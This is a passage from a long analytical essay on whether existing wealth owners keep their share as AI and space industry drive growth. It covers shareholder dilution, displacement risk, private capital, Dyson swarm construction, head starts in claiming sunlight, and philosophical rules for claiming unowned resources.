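Permanent weak links would also change who receives the income. In Jones and Tonetti's simulation where people must always do some of the tasks, capital's share of income eventually falls to zero and all income goes to wages. Workers who owned nothing would then keep pace with the economy, and machine owners would have more reason to worry about falling behind.

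## Whether existing owners can share in newly built capital

An index fund holds only companies already on the stock market. How far its owners fall behind a growing economy depends on how much of the growth goes to new firms and who can invest in them.

### How a market outgrows its shareholders

Suppose ten companies make up the whole stock market and are together worth $1 billion. An investor owns 1 percent of each, for a total of $10 million in shares. Over the next year the ten companies gain $50 million in value, and one of them also sells $20 million of new shares to pay for a factory. A founder starts an eleventh company with $10 million from outside investors. By the end of the year it is worth $30 million, and the founder's stake is worth $20 million.

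The market has grown by 10 percent, to $1.1 billion. The investor's shares have risen in value by only 5 percent, to $10.5 million, so the investor now owns about 0.95 percent of the market, down from 1 percent. This is *dilution*, the fall in existing shareholders' portion of total company value as new firms and new shares appear.

The investor could have avoided more than half of this dilution by reinvesting dividends. If the companies paid out $30 million during the year, the investor received $300,000, enough to buy 1 percent of the shares that the factory owner and the new company sold. That purchase would bring the investor's holdings to $10.8 million, or 0.98 percent of the market. The rest of the dilution came from the founder's shares, which were never offered to others at cost. Those shares are leakage, and their $20 million value is a fifth of the year's growth.

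The same arithmetic applies to index funds. Gârleanu, Panageas and colleagues (2015) point out in *Drifting apart* that an investor who wants to keep holding the whole index must buy shares in each company that joins it. Unless they add savings, they must sell some of their old shares to do so.

### A century of dilution

*Earnings Growth* (Bernstein and Arnott, 2003) measures dilution in two ways, one of which compares growth in dividends per share with GDP growth in 16 countries from 1900 to 2000. On average, dividends per share grew 3.3 percentage points a year more slowly than GDP. The gap was 2.3 points in the seven countries that escaped heavy war damage, and Sweden was the only country where dividends almost kept up.

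Their second method used American share prices from the end of 1925 to the end of 2001. The market's total value grew 5.49 times as much as the price of a typical share, so companies must have increased the number of shares by about 2.3 percent a year, after subtracting buybacks. An investor who started with 1 percent of the market and spent all their dividends would have ended up with 0.18 percent.

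American dividends per share grew by 0.6 percent a year after inflation while the economy grew by 3.3 percent. These figures seem to support Millidge's guess that existing owners capture less than half of new growth, but the comparison leaves out the dividends themselves, which an owner can use to buy new shares.

The same table by Bernstein and Arnott also gives total returns. An investor who reinvested every American dividend earned 6.7 percent a year after inflation, before taxes and fees. Over a century, that investor's holding would have grown about 25 times as much as the economy. With dividends reinvested, holdings grew faster than the economy in 14 of the 16 countries, kept pace with it in Japan and fell just short in Italy.

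Dilution occurred, but for most of the twentieth century it was smaller than what a patient shareholder could reinvest. Bernstein and Arnott warned investors not to expect earnings per share to outgrow GDP. Their evidence supports that warning, but it doesn't show that a diversified owner who reinvests will lose share.

### British farmland

British landowners provide a longer test, because many kept the same land for generations. The law mostly respected their titles. Yet Thomas Piketty and Gabriel Zucman estimate that farmland was worth about four times Britain's national income in 1700 and is worth less than a tenth of it now.

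That is at least a fortyfold fall. Total British wealth was several times national income at both dates, so farmland's share of wealth fell by about as much. Output grew more than a hundredfold over those three centuries, so land could have kept its inflation-adjusted price and still fallen this far relative to output. The decay formula for a fixed endowment predicts a loss of about this size.

Britain's supply of land was fixed, but this didn't protect its landowners, because the country could import food grown on land elsewhere. Parliament repealed the Corn Laws, which taxed imported grain, in 1846. From the 1870s, railways and steamships brought cheap grain from the American prairies, and English rents fell. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which landowners always receive 5 percent of income and nobody can add land in this way.

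However, the estimates track the value of farmland, not the wealth of the families who owned it. When a town spread over a field, the national accounts reclassified the land from farmland to housing, and its owner often became much richer. The Grosvenor family's pastures west of London became Mayfair and Belgravia, and the family is still among the richest in Britain. Other landowners sold fields and bought railway shares or government bonds. A family that did this early enough could have kept its share of wealth even as farmland's share fell to almost nothing.

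Taxes ruined some estates but explain little of the fall in farmland's relative value. Britain's modern estate duty began in 1894 with a top rate of 8 percent, and by then farmland had already lost most of its value relative to national income. When a family sells a field to pay the duty, the field passes to another owner, so taxes can affect farmland's total value only by lowering what buyers are willing to pay.

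Farmland is therefore good evidence about a fixed endowment and weak evidence about an invested one.

### Who captures the value of a new idea

Even an owner who invests in industry may buy into new firms only after the founders have taken their gains. Economists who study this use the term "displacement risk" for the chance that new firms will take profits from existing ones before existing owners can buy in. Gârleanu, Kogan and Panageas (2012) argue in *Displacement risk and asset returns* that this risk helps explain why shares have paid so much more than safe assets.

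In the model, new products compete with old ones. Total output grows, but the share produced by any fixed set of firms shrinks toward zero. An earlier version, *The Demographics of Innovation and Asset Returns* (2009), assumes that new entrepreneurs receive 90 percent of the value of new inventions and existing firms receive the rest.

The 90 percent is an input to the model, but the 2009 paper also looks for displacement in American household spending. It follows people who were already adults by a certain year, such as 1975, and compares their spending with the national average. If the generations shared all the gains and losses from innovation, the ratio of these people's spending to the average would stay constant, but it moved by more than sampling error could explain. In years when their spending fell relative to the average, the shares of established companies also tended to underperform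 those of companies whose value depends on future growth.

That correlation was only 0.27, over about 20 years. The losses also include wages, because in the model innovation makes older workers' skills obsolete. People who own no shares can therefore fall behind too, so the data don't show how much shareholders lost.

*Left Behind* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and Stoffman, 2018; final version published 2020) estimates how innovators and shareholders divide the gains from new projects. In the paper's model, people with ideas sell them to firms and bargain over the price. Innovators keep 77 percent of a new project's value beyond what it costs to build, which leaves about a quarter for owners of publicly traded shares. Innovators here include founders, startup employees, venture capitalists and the executives who decide how to finance new projects.

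There is little data on what private firms are worth, so Kogan and colleagues could not observe this division directly. They chose the values that made their model best match American stock returns, investment and consumption. The 77 percent has a standard error of 39 percentage points, so almost any division would fit the evidence. *Erratum for "Left Behind"* (2020) corrects an equation that failed to account for young households starting with only their future wages. The correction changed little. In the model, established firms now return an average of 6.9 percent a year more than growth firms, up from 6.2 percent, compared with 6.5 percent in the data.

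Even if founders do keep 77 percent of the surplus, their share of the market's total growth would be smaller. The founder in the example turned $10 million into a company worth $30 million, a surplus of $20 million. Keeping 77 percent of that would give the founder about $15 million, or 15 percent of the market's growth that year. The rest of the growth came from older companies and from money that investors put in.

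In the model of Kogan and colleagues, a discovery that makes workers more productive raises the value of existing machines, because workers can use them better, but a discovery that works only in new machines lowers the value of old ones. Better AI chips seem closer to the second kind. Shares in companies that are about to invest in the new machines offer some protection, and an index fund holds some of these shares.

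Bernstein and Arnott also suggest that rapid technological change could hurt shareholders as war did. Obsolescence can make a factory as worthless as bombing can, and replacing it takes new capital from new investors. In the nine countries that suffered heavy war damage, dividends per share grew 4.1 percentage points a year more slowly than the economy. But investors there who reinvested their dividends still earned an average of 4.0 percent a year, while economies grew by 2.7 percent. This comparison suggests that fast obsolescence would reduce owners' returns substantially without ruining them.

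Shareholders may also be compensated for the risk that newcomers will take part of future profits. If investors expect this, they pay less for shares today, so the profits that remain give them a higher return on what they paid. *Drifting apart* estimates that compensation for this displacement risk made up about a third of the extra return on American shares between 1966 and 2012.

### Growth before a company is listed

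An index fund can reinvest only in companies whose shares it can buy. According to Trammell and Patel, private firms held 8 percent of American nonfinancial corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 percent today.

Innovation has also shifted toward unlisted firms. *Private Innovation and Wealth Inequality* finds that unlisted American firms' share of the value of corporate patents, after research costs, rose from 16.5 percent in 1979 to 38.9 percent in 2015. *Private Capital Markets and Inequality* (2025) reports that the share of early-stage companies' funding that came from wealthy Americans tripled between 2004 and 2022.

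Trammell and Patel attribute much of the shift to secrecy. Outsiders can easily count a company's trucks, but they struggle to value a promising technology, and publishing the details may help competitors. Small investors can't afford to examine the technology privately, so they offer less for the shares than large investors do, and the company has less reason to sell to them.

The stock market still matters, even though the number of listed American companies has halved since the beginning of the century. Roe and Wang emphasise in *Half the Firms, Twice the Profits* that listed companies' profits doubled between 1996 and 2022. Listed companies also own stakes in private ones, such as Microsoft's stake in OpenAI. An index investor loses share to private firms only if those firms grow faster than the market, whatever their current size. But if fast-growing firms stay private for longer, fewer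 new shares reach the stock market, and dilution there may look low just when outsiders are missing the most growth.

SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic all grew very large before ordinary investors could buy their shares on an exchange. Fortune (2026) notes that their private investors included pension funds, so some workers had a small stake without choosing to. SpaceX listed in June 2026, and Morningstar's *The SpaceX IPO* (2026) named OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that might follow.

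Several index providers changed their rules to admit such companies sooner. World Advisors, a financial advice firm, compares the new waiting periods:

| Index | Earliest entry for a very large new listing | Must be profitable? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Russell 1000 | 5 trading days | No |
| CRSP US Total Market | 5 trading days | No |
| Nasdaq-100 | 15 trading days | No |
| S&P 500 | 12 months | Yes |

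The S&P 500 requires a company to have made a profit in its latest quarter and over its last four quarters combined. SpaceX lost $4.9 billion in 2025 and $4.3 billion in the first three months of 2026, so it may have to wait well beyond June 2027, the earliest date the 12-month rule allows. The delay matters because funds track the S&P 500 far more than the other indexes. *SpaceX is Breaking Capitalism (& Indexing)* cites S&P's estimate that $13 trillion automatically tracks it, compared with about $1.5 trillion for the Nasdaq-100.

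Faster entry can make index funds pay more for new shares. Goldman Sachs estimated that the Nasdaq rule could force funds to buy up to $60 billion of shares, according to another Fortune article (2026). Other traders know that the funds have to buy, so they can buy first. Traders Union's *SpaceX IPO pushes index providers to reassess inclusion rules* cites a Reuters finding that shares of fast-tracked new listings have outperformed similar shares by 5 percentage points before joining an index, then lost more than half of that gain within two weeks.

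Overpaying by a few percent is a small loss compared with missing a company's growth from nothing. Suppose a company reaches a value of $500 billion before it lists and then doubles. An index fund that buys on the first day shares in the second $500 billion but pays full price for the first. The 2026 rule changes shorten the delay after a listing by months, but they don't give index funds a share of the growth before it.

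### When the founders are AIs

Today's leakage goes to other people. Full automation could change both the size of the leak and who receives it.

Kogan and colleagues argue that innovators gain so much partly because ideas come from people. An inventor can't sell investors a claim on ideas they haven't had yet, and one who feels underpaid can leave and start a rival company. Good ideas may also be scarcer than money to finance them, which helps innovators bargain.

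A company that owns an AI inventor would own the AI's ideas from the beginning, and the AI couldn't resign. If many copies of an AI could produce good ideas, factories and computers might become scarcer than ideas, and their owners could demand a larger share of the gains. This supports Trammell and Patel's expectation that AI founders will enrich whoever owns them, and it suggests that leakage could fall well below today's level.

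The owners might still be a small group. If three private companies owned all the best AI inventors, their shareholders would receive the gains that founders receive now. The human share of wealth wouldn't fall, but the share held by someone with an index fund still would.

The human share of wealth would shrink if the AI founder owned itself, because its $20 million stake would then belong to a non-human. If humans lost a fifth of the growth on their wealth this way in every doubling, they would have about 1 percent of all wealth after 44 doublings. Such an AI might sell some shares to raise money, but it would presumably keep a stake.

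Human owners might also lose an advantage that protected patient shareholders in the twentieth century, whose wealth could outgrow the economy because other owners spent much of their income. In a fully automated economy, an investor who spends nothing still gains share as long as newcomers take a smaller fraction of the investor's wealth each year than the average owner spends of their own. If newcomers take 2 percent and the average owner spends 5 percent, the investor's wealth grows 3 percentage points a year faster than total wealth. If most wealth belonged to AIs that spent almost nothing, even a 1 percent loss to newcomers would shrink the investor's share.

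Historical returns show that new firms needn't impoverish existing shareholders when owners spend much of their income on houses, holidays and school fees. They can't show whether the same would be true with AI owners, who may not spend their income this way.

### Whether AI would make indexing easier

Millidge argues that nobody can index an economy during an upheaval, partly because new firms are hard to find and judge. AI could make both tasks much easier. Trammell and Patel suggest that it might help investors value secret technologies, or pool small savings into funds large enough to invest in private companies. They still doubt that the gap between rich and poor investors' returns will disappear.

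*Finance in a Time of Disruptive Growth* (Gârleanu and Panageas, 2022) treats the financial industry as a costly way to share the gains and losses from new technology. In the 2017 version of the paper, private investments pay more than public ones, but the gap narrows as the industry grows. If AI did the industry's work for much less, people could presumably afford more of it, and the gap might narrow further.

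Better analysis doesn't help if a company won't show outsiders what it has. An AI inspector might solve this by examining the company's technology, reporting only a fair price for its shares, and then deleting everything it saw. Investors and the company would both have to trust it, but they already trust human auditors with similar secrets.

Companies also need a reason to accept small investors' money. Today, listing on a stock market raises a great deal of capital and makes shares easier to sell. Trammell and Patel point out that if a few people owned nearly everything, a company would gain little from listing to collect what they call "everyone else's nickels". Indexing could become technically easy at the same time as companies lost their reason to let ordinary people invest.

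Governments could widen access to new investments without taking anything from existing owners. Trammell and Patel mention lighter rules for listed companies, stricter ones for private companies, and more freedom for banks to invest their customers' savings. Existing policy sometimes does the opposite. *Private Capital Markets and Inequality* finds that when the United States expanded a tax break for investors in certain small businesses, eligible companies became 3.5 percentage points more likely to stay private.

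Fast growth may be a harder problem. If the economy doubles every 20 years, an index fund that waits 12 months misses little of a typical company's growth. If the economy doubles every year, a company that keeps pace doubles while the fund waits, and one that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold. An AI-run fund could avoid the wait by offering money to every new company on the day it starts. But it would back a huge number of failures, as venture capitalists do, and the most promising founders could still turn it down.

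## How much is unclaimed, and whether the first claimant wins

Sunlight beyond the Earth has no owner, unlike a company, whose founder can turn down an investor's money. The Sun emits about 2.2 billion times as much light as the Earth receives, so humans who kept only the Earth's share would own almost none of the Sun's light.

It could be a long time before anyone needs the rest. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) models energy demand rising until it equals the Sun's whole output, which it calls the "Dyson limit". Demand would reach that limit in about a thousand years at 3 percent annual growth, or in 44 years if it doubled every year. Further growth would require energy from other stars and, eventually, expansion at the speed of light.

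Catching the sunlight also takes matter, though perhaps not very much. The slight pressure of sunlight would blow away a collector that was too thin. *Micron-Scale Technosignatures* (2026) calculates that a swarm of collectors at the Earth's distance from the Sun must therefore weigh at least 2 × 10²⁰ kilograms. That is less than a tenth of the mass of the asteroid belt and less than a thousandth of the mass of Mercury. Collectors that did useful work would weigh more.

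### A swarm that pays for its own construction

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, asked whether a civilisation could send probes to every galaxy it could reach. If that is easy, it is more surprising that we see no aliens. The launches would need up to six hours of the Sun's full output, which Armstrong and Sandberg propose to collect by taking Mercury apart and turning it into a Dyson swarm.

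Machines start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. The panels power launchers that throw rock into space, where factories turn it into solar collectors. The collectors orbit the Sun and beam energy back to Mercury, so the launchers can throw more rock to make more collectors.

Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the sunlight hitting a collector reaches Mercury as usable energy. A tenth of this energy lifts rock off the planet, which takes about nine megajoules per kilogram, and the rest is used to process material or is lost. They also assume that half of Mercury's material is suitable for making collectors, and that making a batch and moving it into the right orbit takes five years.

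Rock takes five years to become working collectors, but each square kilometre of collector supplies enough energy to launch the material for about 140 more every year. The swarm eventually roughly triples in size each year. In the model, Mercury is gone after 31 years and 85 days, and most of it disappears in the last four years. The final batch of rock would presumably need another five years to be converted.

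Even a swarm that was a thousandth complete would catch about 2.2 million times as much sunlight as the Earth does, and at that growth rate it would be only six or seven years from completion.

Armstrong and Sandberg argue that the details matter little, because exponential growth would complete the swarm within a few cycles. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026) also says that a swarm could be built from Mercury within decades, but it relies on the same feedback between collectors and mining, so it adds little independent evidence.

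The time a colony would need to grow to the mass of Mercury depends mainly on how fast its equipment can multiply. A colony that started at a billion kilograms would have to double about 48 times. This would take four years if it doubled every month, or 48 years if it doubled every year, the rate Binder calculates for a fully automated economy on Earth.

### Would Mercury melt first?

The fastest part of the plan sends a large fraction of the Sun's power to Mercury, a small planet that has to shed the waste heat. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* calculates that if all of the Sun's output became heat on Mercury, the surface would reach about 97,000 kelvin. Most of Mercury's rock and metal would melt at around 2,000 kelvin, and the most heat-resistant materials melt at around 4,000.

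The launchers would therefore have to run more slowly. The essay assumes that they produce one unit of heat for every unit of energy that goes into lifting rock. At 4,000 kelvin, Mercury could radiate heat fast enough for the launchers to lift the whole planet in about 50 years, compared with about 850 years at 2,000 kelvin. These times may be too short, because Armstrong and Sandberg assume that only a tenth of the energy goes into lifting. If the other nine tenths became heat on Mercury, lifting the planet would take almost five centuries even at 4,000 kelvin. Beren Millidge's expectation that a Dyson swarm would take centuries looks reasonable if builders have to dismantle a planet.

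Building a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun would probably leave most of Mercury intact. Armstrong and Sandberg allow almost four kilograms of material for each square metre of collector, about the same as a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. But they expect the reflecting film to be closer to a thousandth of a millimetre thick, with struts to support it. Iron film that thin, surrounding the Sun at Mercury's distance, would use about a thousandth of Mercury's mass. Under the essay's assumptions, lifting that much at 2,000 kelvin would take about a year and a half. Struts and generators would add weight, but even a swarm many times heavier than the film would use only a small part of the planet.

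Builders could also mine asteroids, which are cold, easy to leave, and far enough apart to radiate heat. So the heat problem is a strong objection to dismantling Mercury in 31 years, but a much weaker one to building a swarm within a century.

Some critics have also argued that the second law of thermodynamics forbids concentrating so much sunlight on one planet. That is true of mirrors, because focused sunlight can't heat a surface beyond the temperature of the Sun's surface, about 5,800 kelvin. But Armstrong and Sandberg's collectors could turn the light into electricity and send it as microwaves, which that limit doesn't rule out.

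A finished swarm would also need maintenance. *Ground to Dust* (2025) studies how debris from one collision could cause others and destroy a very large swarm. Each owner would depend on neighbours to keep their collectors under control, so even the first claimant might have to cooperate with later ones.

### If claims follow economic size

A country could outgrow the rest of the world without attacking anyone, by taking control of resources that nobody owns. Tom Davidson calls this the Grabbing New Resources Argument in an essay for Forethought.

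Whether this would change anyone's share depends on how countries divide the new resources. If a country that produces 60 percent of the world's output can claim only 60 percent of the solar system, its relative size stays the same. Other countries would have good reason to demand at least their proportional part, since a country that controlled all of the Sun's energy could dominate them. But the leader might reassure them by credibly promising to respect their sovereignty. If it could then claim more than 90 percent, it would go from a modest majority to near-total economic dominance. Davidson thinks this is plausible but doesn't try to settle the question.

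Even claims proportional to economic output could make a temporary lead permanent. Countries that have fallen behind can normally catch up once technology stops improving. But if a leader with 90 percent of world output has already claimed 90 percent of the solar system's sunlight, the others can copy all its technology and still have only the remaining 10 percent. *How to make the future better* warns that a company could turn a temporary technological advantage into lasting superiority in the same way.

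Permanent first claims to sunlight could protect the human share of wealth or keep it low. If humans still owned 99 percent of everything when the sunlight was claimed, and claimed it in proportion to their wealth, they would get 99 percent of it. An AI that became rich later would have to buy or rent sunlight from them. If the human share had already fallen to 1 percent, people would have no second frontier nearby where they could regain what they had lost.

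The split also depends on what claims are proportional to. Suppose humans own 90 percent of the world's wealth, half of it in houses and cash, and AIs own the other 10 percent, all in machines. If claims are proportional to productive capital, humans get 45 of every 55 parts of the frontier, or about 82 percent. A family that owns only a house gets none, even if the rule is applied fairly.

### What a head start is worth

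When equipment multiplies quickly, starting early can matter more than starting big. Suppose two groups launch identical swarms that triple every year, as Armstrong and Sandberg's roughly does, and draw on the same material until it runs out.

| Leader's head start | Leader's share of the finished swarm |
| --- | --- |
| None | 50% |
| 6 months | 63% |
| 1 year | 75% |
| 2 years | 90% |
| 5 years | 99.6% |

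A country with 40 percent of the world's output could therefore end up with two thirds of the swarm by starting a year before a country with 60 percent, if each starts with equipment in proportion to its economy.

A latecomer could compensate by starting with more equipment, but the price rises quickly. After four years, the leader's swarm is 81 times its original size. If the leader began with $1 billion of equipment, a rival would need $81 billion of the same equipment to catch up, plus enough rockets to launch it.

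Some people who work on space governance worry that a single company or country could gain control of most of the Sun's energy. In their scenario, an asteroid-mining company might begin by making solar panels from its own ore to power its mines. Rivals could mistake this for ordinary mining until the company was years ahead. The mines, refineries and launch systems it had already built would also give it an advantage.

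Sceptics reply that anyone who could build such machines in space could probably build them on Earth too, and would already be racing to expand. In an economy that triples every year, waiting one year forgoes as much growth as waiting 37 years at today's 3 percent, so everyone able to start would start at once. If that shortened the leader's head start to a month, the leader would get only about 52 percent of the swarm.

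This is a good reply if several groups get the technology at about the same time. It doesn't help much if one group invents the technology and the others need two years to copy it, because they can't start until then. A leader also might not need space, since energy use on Earth can still double about 13 times, which leaves plenty of room for a country to get far ahead at home.

Other sceptics think the discussion is premature. Engineers have barely begun to develop self-replicating factories in space, and the groups working on mining, refining and power transmission are mostly small and separate. One sceptic compared the remaining gap to the one between a medieval blacksmith and a modern battery factory. Closing it quickly might take a research programme larger than Apollo, which would be hard to hide. That makes a secret head start much less likely, but an open one could still be harmful.

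Arriving first might not secure the sunlight either. A later builder could put collectors closer to the Sun and shade the earlier ones, leaving the first owner with panels that receive no light. Rivals might keep moving inward until the heat made a closer orbit too expensive, and the group with the best design could win even if it started late. Secure property rights would prevent this only if they covered the light reaching a collector as well as the collector itself.

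### Why natural resources earn so little now

The natural resources people already own earn little income, which may seem odd if unclaimed resources are so important. Eden and Kuruc (2024), in *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size*, find that less than 5 percent of world income goes to natural resources, counting fossil fuels, minerals, timber, cropland and pasture. That share has shown no trend over the past half century, even though the number of people sharing the world's land doubled.

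The figure leaves out urban land, and including it would make the figure much higher. Trammell and Patel conclude from the low share that even if the poorest countries owned all the world's natural resources, it would probably be a long time before they received more than 5 percent of world income, if they ever did.

If resources receive a low share of income, extra resources are not worth much on their own. If that share were always 5 percent, doubling the supply of resources and changing nothing else would raise output by only about 3.5 percent. Multiplying the supply by 2.2 billion would raise output about threefold. Davidson suggests that harnessing the Sun's full output might increase the economy a billionfold if raw materials weren't a bottleneck.

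Both figures can be right. Extra sunlight is nearly useless until somebody builds collectors to catch it and machines to use it. Those machines would also need workers today, but not under full automation. If sunlight and machines both increased a billionfold, output could too.

If the resource share of income stayed at 5 percent, someone who claimed the entire Sun and rented out the light would earn only 5 percent of all income, and the owners of the machines would earn the rest. An investor who missed the original claims could therefore still do well by owning machines. The claimant would have a much stronger position if they refused to rent and kept the sunlight for their own machines.

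Trammell and Patel expect the resource share to stay low, perhaps for a long time, and then presumably rise to 100 percent as technology approaches its limits and solar panels and robot factories fill the world. While good sites are plentiful, a robot owner who dislikes the rent at one site can move to another, so rents stay low and most of the income goes to robot owners. Once every good site is occupied, a new robot can run only on energy that another machine was using. Sunlight then gains value as robots multiply, just as labor gained value as tools became plentiful. Because the supply of sunlight is fixed, robot owners bid against one another for it until most of the income goes to whoever owns it.

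The present 5 percent is therefore weak evidence about the end of the process. It shows that land and minerals are not holding back today's economy very much, but we can't use it to predict what sunlight will be worth when collectors surround the Sun.

The delay would make early claims cheap if people could buy them. Suppose a claim will be worth $1 million in 40 years and pays nothing before then, while capital earns 30 percent a year. An investor should pay only about $28 for the claim now, because $28 invested in machines would grow to $1 million over the same period. Someone who missed the first sale but earned the full 30 percent could buy a claim later and be no worse off than the first buyers. But a first claimant who paid nothing would gain a larger share of total wealth and reduce everyone else's share, even without taking anything that anyone owned.

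### What companies are doing in space now

According to *Outsourcing the final frontier* (2026), the space economy exceeds $600 billion, equivalent to about half a percent of world output. Companies now lead it instead of government agencies. Most of the money still comes from serving customers on Earth, through services such as communications and navigation.

Asteroid mining has hardly started. Japan's Hayabusa2 mission brought back about five grams of the asteroid Ryugu in 2020, and NASA's OSIRIS-REx returned about 120 grams of Bennu in 2023. Companies such as AstroForge and Karman+ have raised tens of millions of dollars to mine asteroids, a tiny fraction of what a self-sustaining industry in space would cost.

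Plans for data centres in orbit are further along. In January 2026, SpaceX asked the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for permission to launch up to a million of them. The company described the project as a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization" (quoted in FCC, 2026), meaning one that can use all the power of its star. SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) defends the plan as a way to meet growing demand for AI computing with abundant solar energy.

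In November, the FCC approved SpaceX's plan for a constellation of one million orbital data center satellites. *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers* (Neenan, 2026) reports that SpaceX must have the first satellite in orbit by November 2033 and complete the constellation by November 2040. The FCC also restricted the radio frequencies SpaceX may use and required safeguards against interference, but CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation* notes that questions remain about crowded orbits and whether the technology will work.

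A million satellites would be a vast project by present standards, but they would catch a negligible share of the Sun's energy. Each would be 70 to 75 metres in size, according to Szondy (2026), in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*. Even if each were a solid square 75 metres on a side, together they would catch less than 8 terawatts of sunlight, which is about a fifty-trillionth of the Sun's output and less than a twenty-thousandth of what reaches the Earth.

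Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) lists Google, Blue Origin and several startups among the companies besides SpaceX that plan to build data centers in orbit, and says that a Chinese constellation of 12 satellites has already run one of Alibaba's AI models there. A solar panel in a suitable orbit produces three to five times as much energy as it would at a good site on Earth. The main obstacle is the launch cost, now about $1,500 per kilogram.

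Forethought estimates that orbital data centres would cost about the same as those on Earth if launches cost $100 per kilogram. One gigawatt of computing would then cost $35 billion over five years in orbit, compared with $37.6 billion for a data centre connected to the grid. SpaceX could reach that launch price by flying each Starship about ten times. Forethought expects orbital data centres to remain a small part of the total before 2030, but thinks they could account for much or even most new computing capacity during the 2030s, assuming AI has not transformed the economy by then.

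The comparison may favour orbit too much. A commenter on a forum copy of *will we really put data centers in space* objected that the article writes off computing hardware on the same schedule in orbit and on the ground. If chips are still useful when a satellite reaches the end of its life, a data centre on the ground can keep using them. The commenter also suspected that equipment would fail more often in space, where nobody can replace it.

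Early leads in space have sometimes lasted. Phenomenal World (2026) argues that the United States' early dominance in satellites and the rules for using them gave private companies durable advantages. But those companies needed access to orbits and radio frequencies, which are scarce near the Earth. Their advantage may not carry over to collecting sunlight elsewhere around the Sun, where there is far more room.

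SpaceX also leads in launching, with its closest competitors three to five years behind on key milestones by Forethought's estimate. Forethought considers Starship the only near-term way to put computing in orbit on a large scale. In its slow scenario, SpaceX makes 1,095 launches in 2031 and puts about 4 gigawatts of computing into orbit. At that capacity per launch, reaching even a billionth of the Sun's output would take about 100 billion launches, so nobody is likely to build a Dyson swarm by launching all of it from Earth.

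As long as everything in orbit comes from factories on the ground, a company that starts three years early gains about three years of launches, and a richer rival can still overtake it by building more rockets. The lead would matter much more if the machines mined their own material and tripled in number every year, because by the time the rival started, the leader would have 27 times as many machines as it began with.

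## Who may claim what nobody owns, and proposals for sharing it

A company with 27 times as many machines as its rival keeps the sunlight and asteroids it reaches only if other people recognise its claim. Secure rights to existing property don't settle whether people should recognise that claim. If an unowned meadow lies between two farms, a court can protect both farmers' titles without deciding who gets the meadow.

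This also makes bargaining harder. A commenter in a forum discussion of AI governance pointed out that countries negotiating over things on Earth can agree that if the talks fail, everyone keeps what they own and nobody starts a war. Unclaimed resources have no such fallback. Any proposed fallback will leave some country worse off than a free-for-all would, and that country may refuse it.

Philosophers and lawyers have mostly defended three rules for unowned things: they go to whoever takes them first, to whoever owns something they are attached to, or to everybody.

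### Whoever takes it first

Under the rule of first possession, an unowned thing belongs to whoever takes it first, as a fish in the open sea belongs to whoever catches it. The rule needs no authority to divide things up, and it rewards people for finding and developing them. John Locke gave its classic defence in 1689. He argued that people own their labour, so someone who gathers acorns or ploughs wild land mixes something they own with something nobody owns, and the result becomes theirs. Locke added the condition that "enough, and as good" must be left for others. For example, a man who drinks from a river harms nobody, because the rest of the river is still there.

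Robert Nozick examined this argument in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), asking why someone who mixes their labour with a thing should gain the thing instead of losing the labour. Someone who pours a can of tomato juice into the sea doesn't come to own the sea. He also showed that Locke's condition may rule out all property when the supply is finite. Suppose people take plots of land one by one until Z finds none left. Y took the last plot and left Z without one, so Y broke the condition. But then X, who took the plot before that, left Y with no plot that Y could rightly take, so X broke it too. The same reasoning applies to everyone who took a plot earlier, back to the first person.

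Nozick weakened the condition to require only that a person who takes something not leave others worse off than they would be if it had stayed unowned and free to use. Losing the chance to claim it themselves doesn't count as being worse off, and benefits they get from private ownership, such as cheaper goods, can make up for what they lose. The condition still forbids someone from taking the only water hole in a desert and charging whatever they like.

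The two conditions lead to very different results for sunlight. A swarm of collectors that doubles in size every year leaves at least half of the Sun's light free until a year before it is finished. Growing from today's energy use to the Sun's full output takes 44 doublings, and for the first 43 the swarm's owners could truthfully say that there was plenty left. By Locke's standard, the problem would appear only in the final year, when it was too late for anyone else to start.

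Nozick's standard might allow one company to claim all the sunlight that misses the Earth. Nobody uses that sunlight, so the claim would leave everybody as well off as before, provided the company didn't shade the planet. The human share of wealth could fall to almost nothing without violating the standard. The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that Nozick compares private ownership only with leaving the thing unowned, when people could also have claimed it themselves or shared it. Because the Sun supplies nearly all the energy within reach, this objection seems decisive to anyone who cares about people's share of wealth, though it matters much less to someone who only wants people to be comfortable.

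First possession also wastes resources, because people race. Suppose an asteroid mine costs $100 million to build and has no customers until 2060, when it will be worth $1 billion. The sensible time to build it is 2060, but if the asteroid belongs to whoever builds first, anyone who waits will lose it. At a 10 percent return, $100 million invested in 2036 grows to about $1 billion by 2060, so a builder could start as early as 2036 and still break even, and competition pushes somebody to build then. The mine stands idle for 24 years, and the race uses up the asteroid's whole value, because the winner earns no more than they would have elsewhere.

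Over longer distances, a race to claim resources would use up energy as well as money. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) discusses a free-for-all in which people spend much of a star's energy pushing their probes closer to the speed of light so that they arrive first. Nobody knows whether a star's energy can be harvested that quickly, so the waste could be small. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* lists another concern, that a rush makes it harder for humanity to reach agreements later.

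Letting people claim things without building anything would stop the race, but it would give the most to whoever wrote the longest list. In a LessWrong discussion, one commenter claimed the undiscovered galaxy nearest to a point 2,204,545,130 light years from Earth. The commenter later explained that this was almost serious, because if AI is going to respect property rights, people might as well establish them now. Legal systems usually require some real control or work before they recognise a claim, and that requirement would bring the race back.

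### Whoever owns what it is attached to

The owner of a cow owns its calf, and when a river slowly deposits soil on a bank, the soil belongs to the owner of the bank. Under this rule, nobody races to claim new property, because everyone knows in advance who will get it.

Countries used it to divide up much of the ocean. Under the law of the sea, a country controls the fish and minerals within 200 nautical miles of its coast. A small inhabited island far from any neighbour gives its owner rights to about 430,000 square kilometres of sea, roughly the area of California. The owner did nothing to deserve those rights, and a landlocked country gets none.

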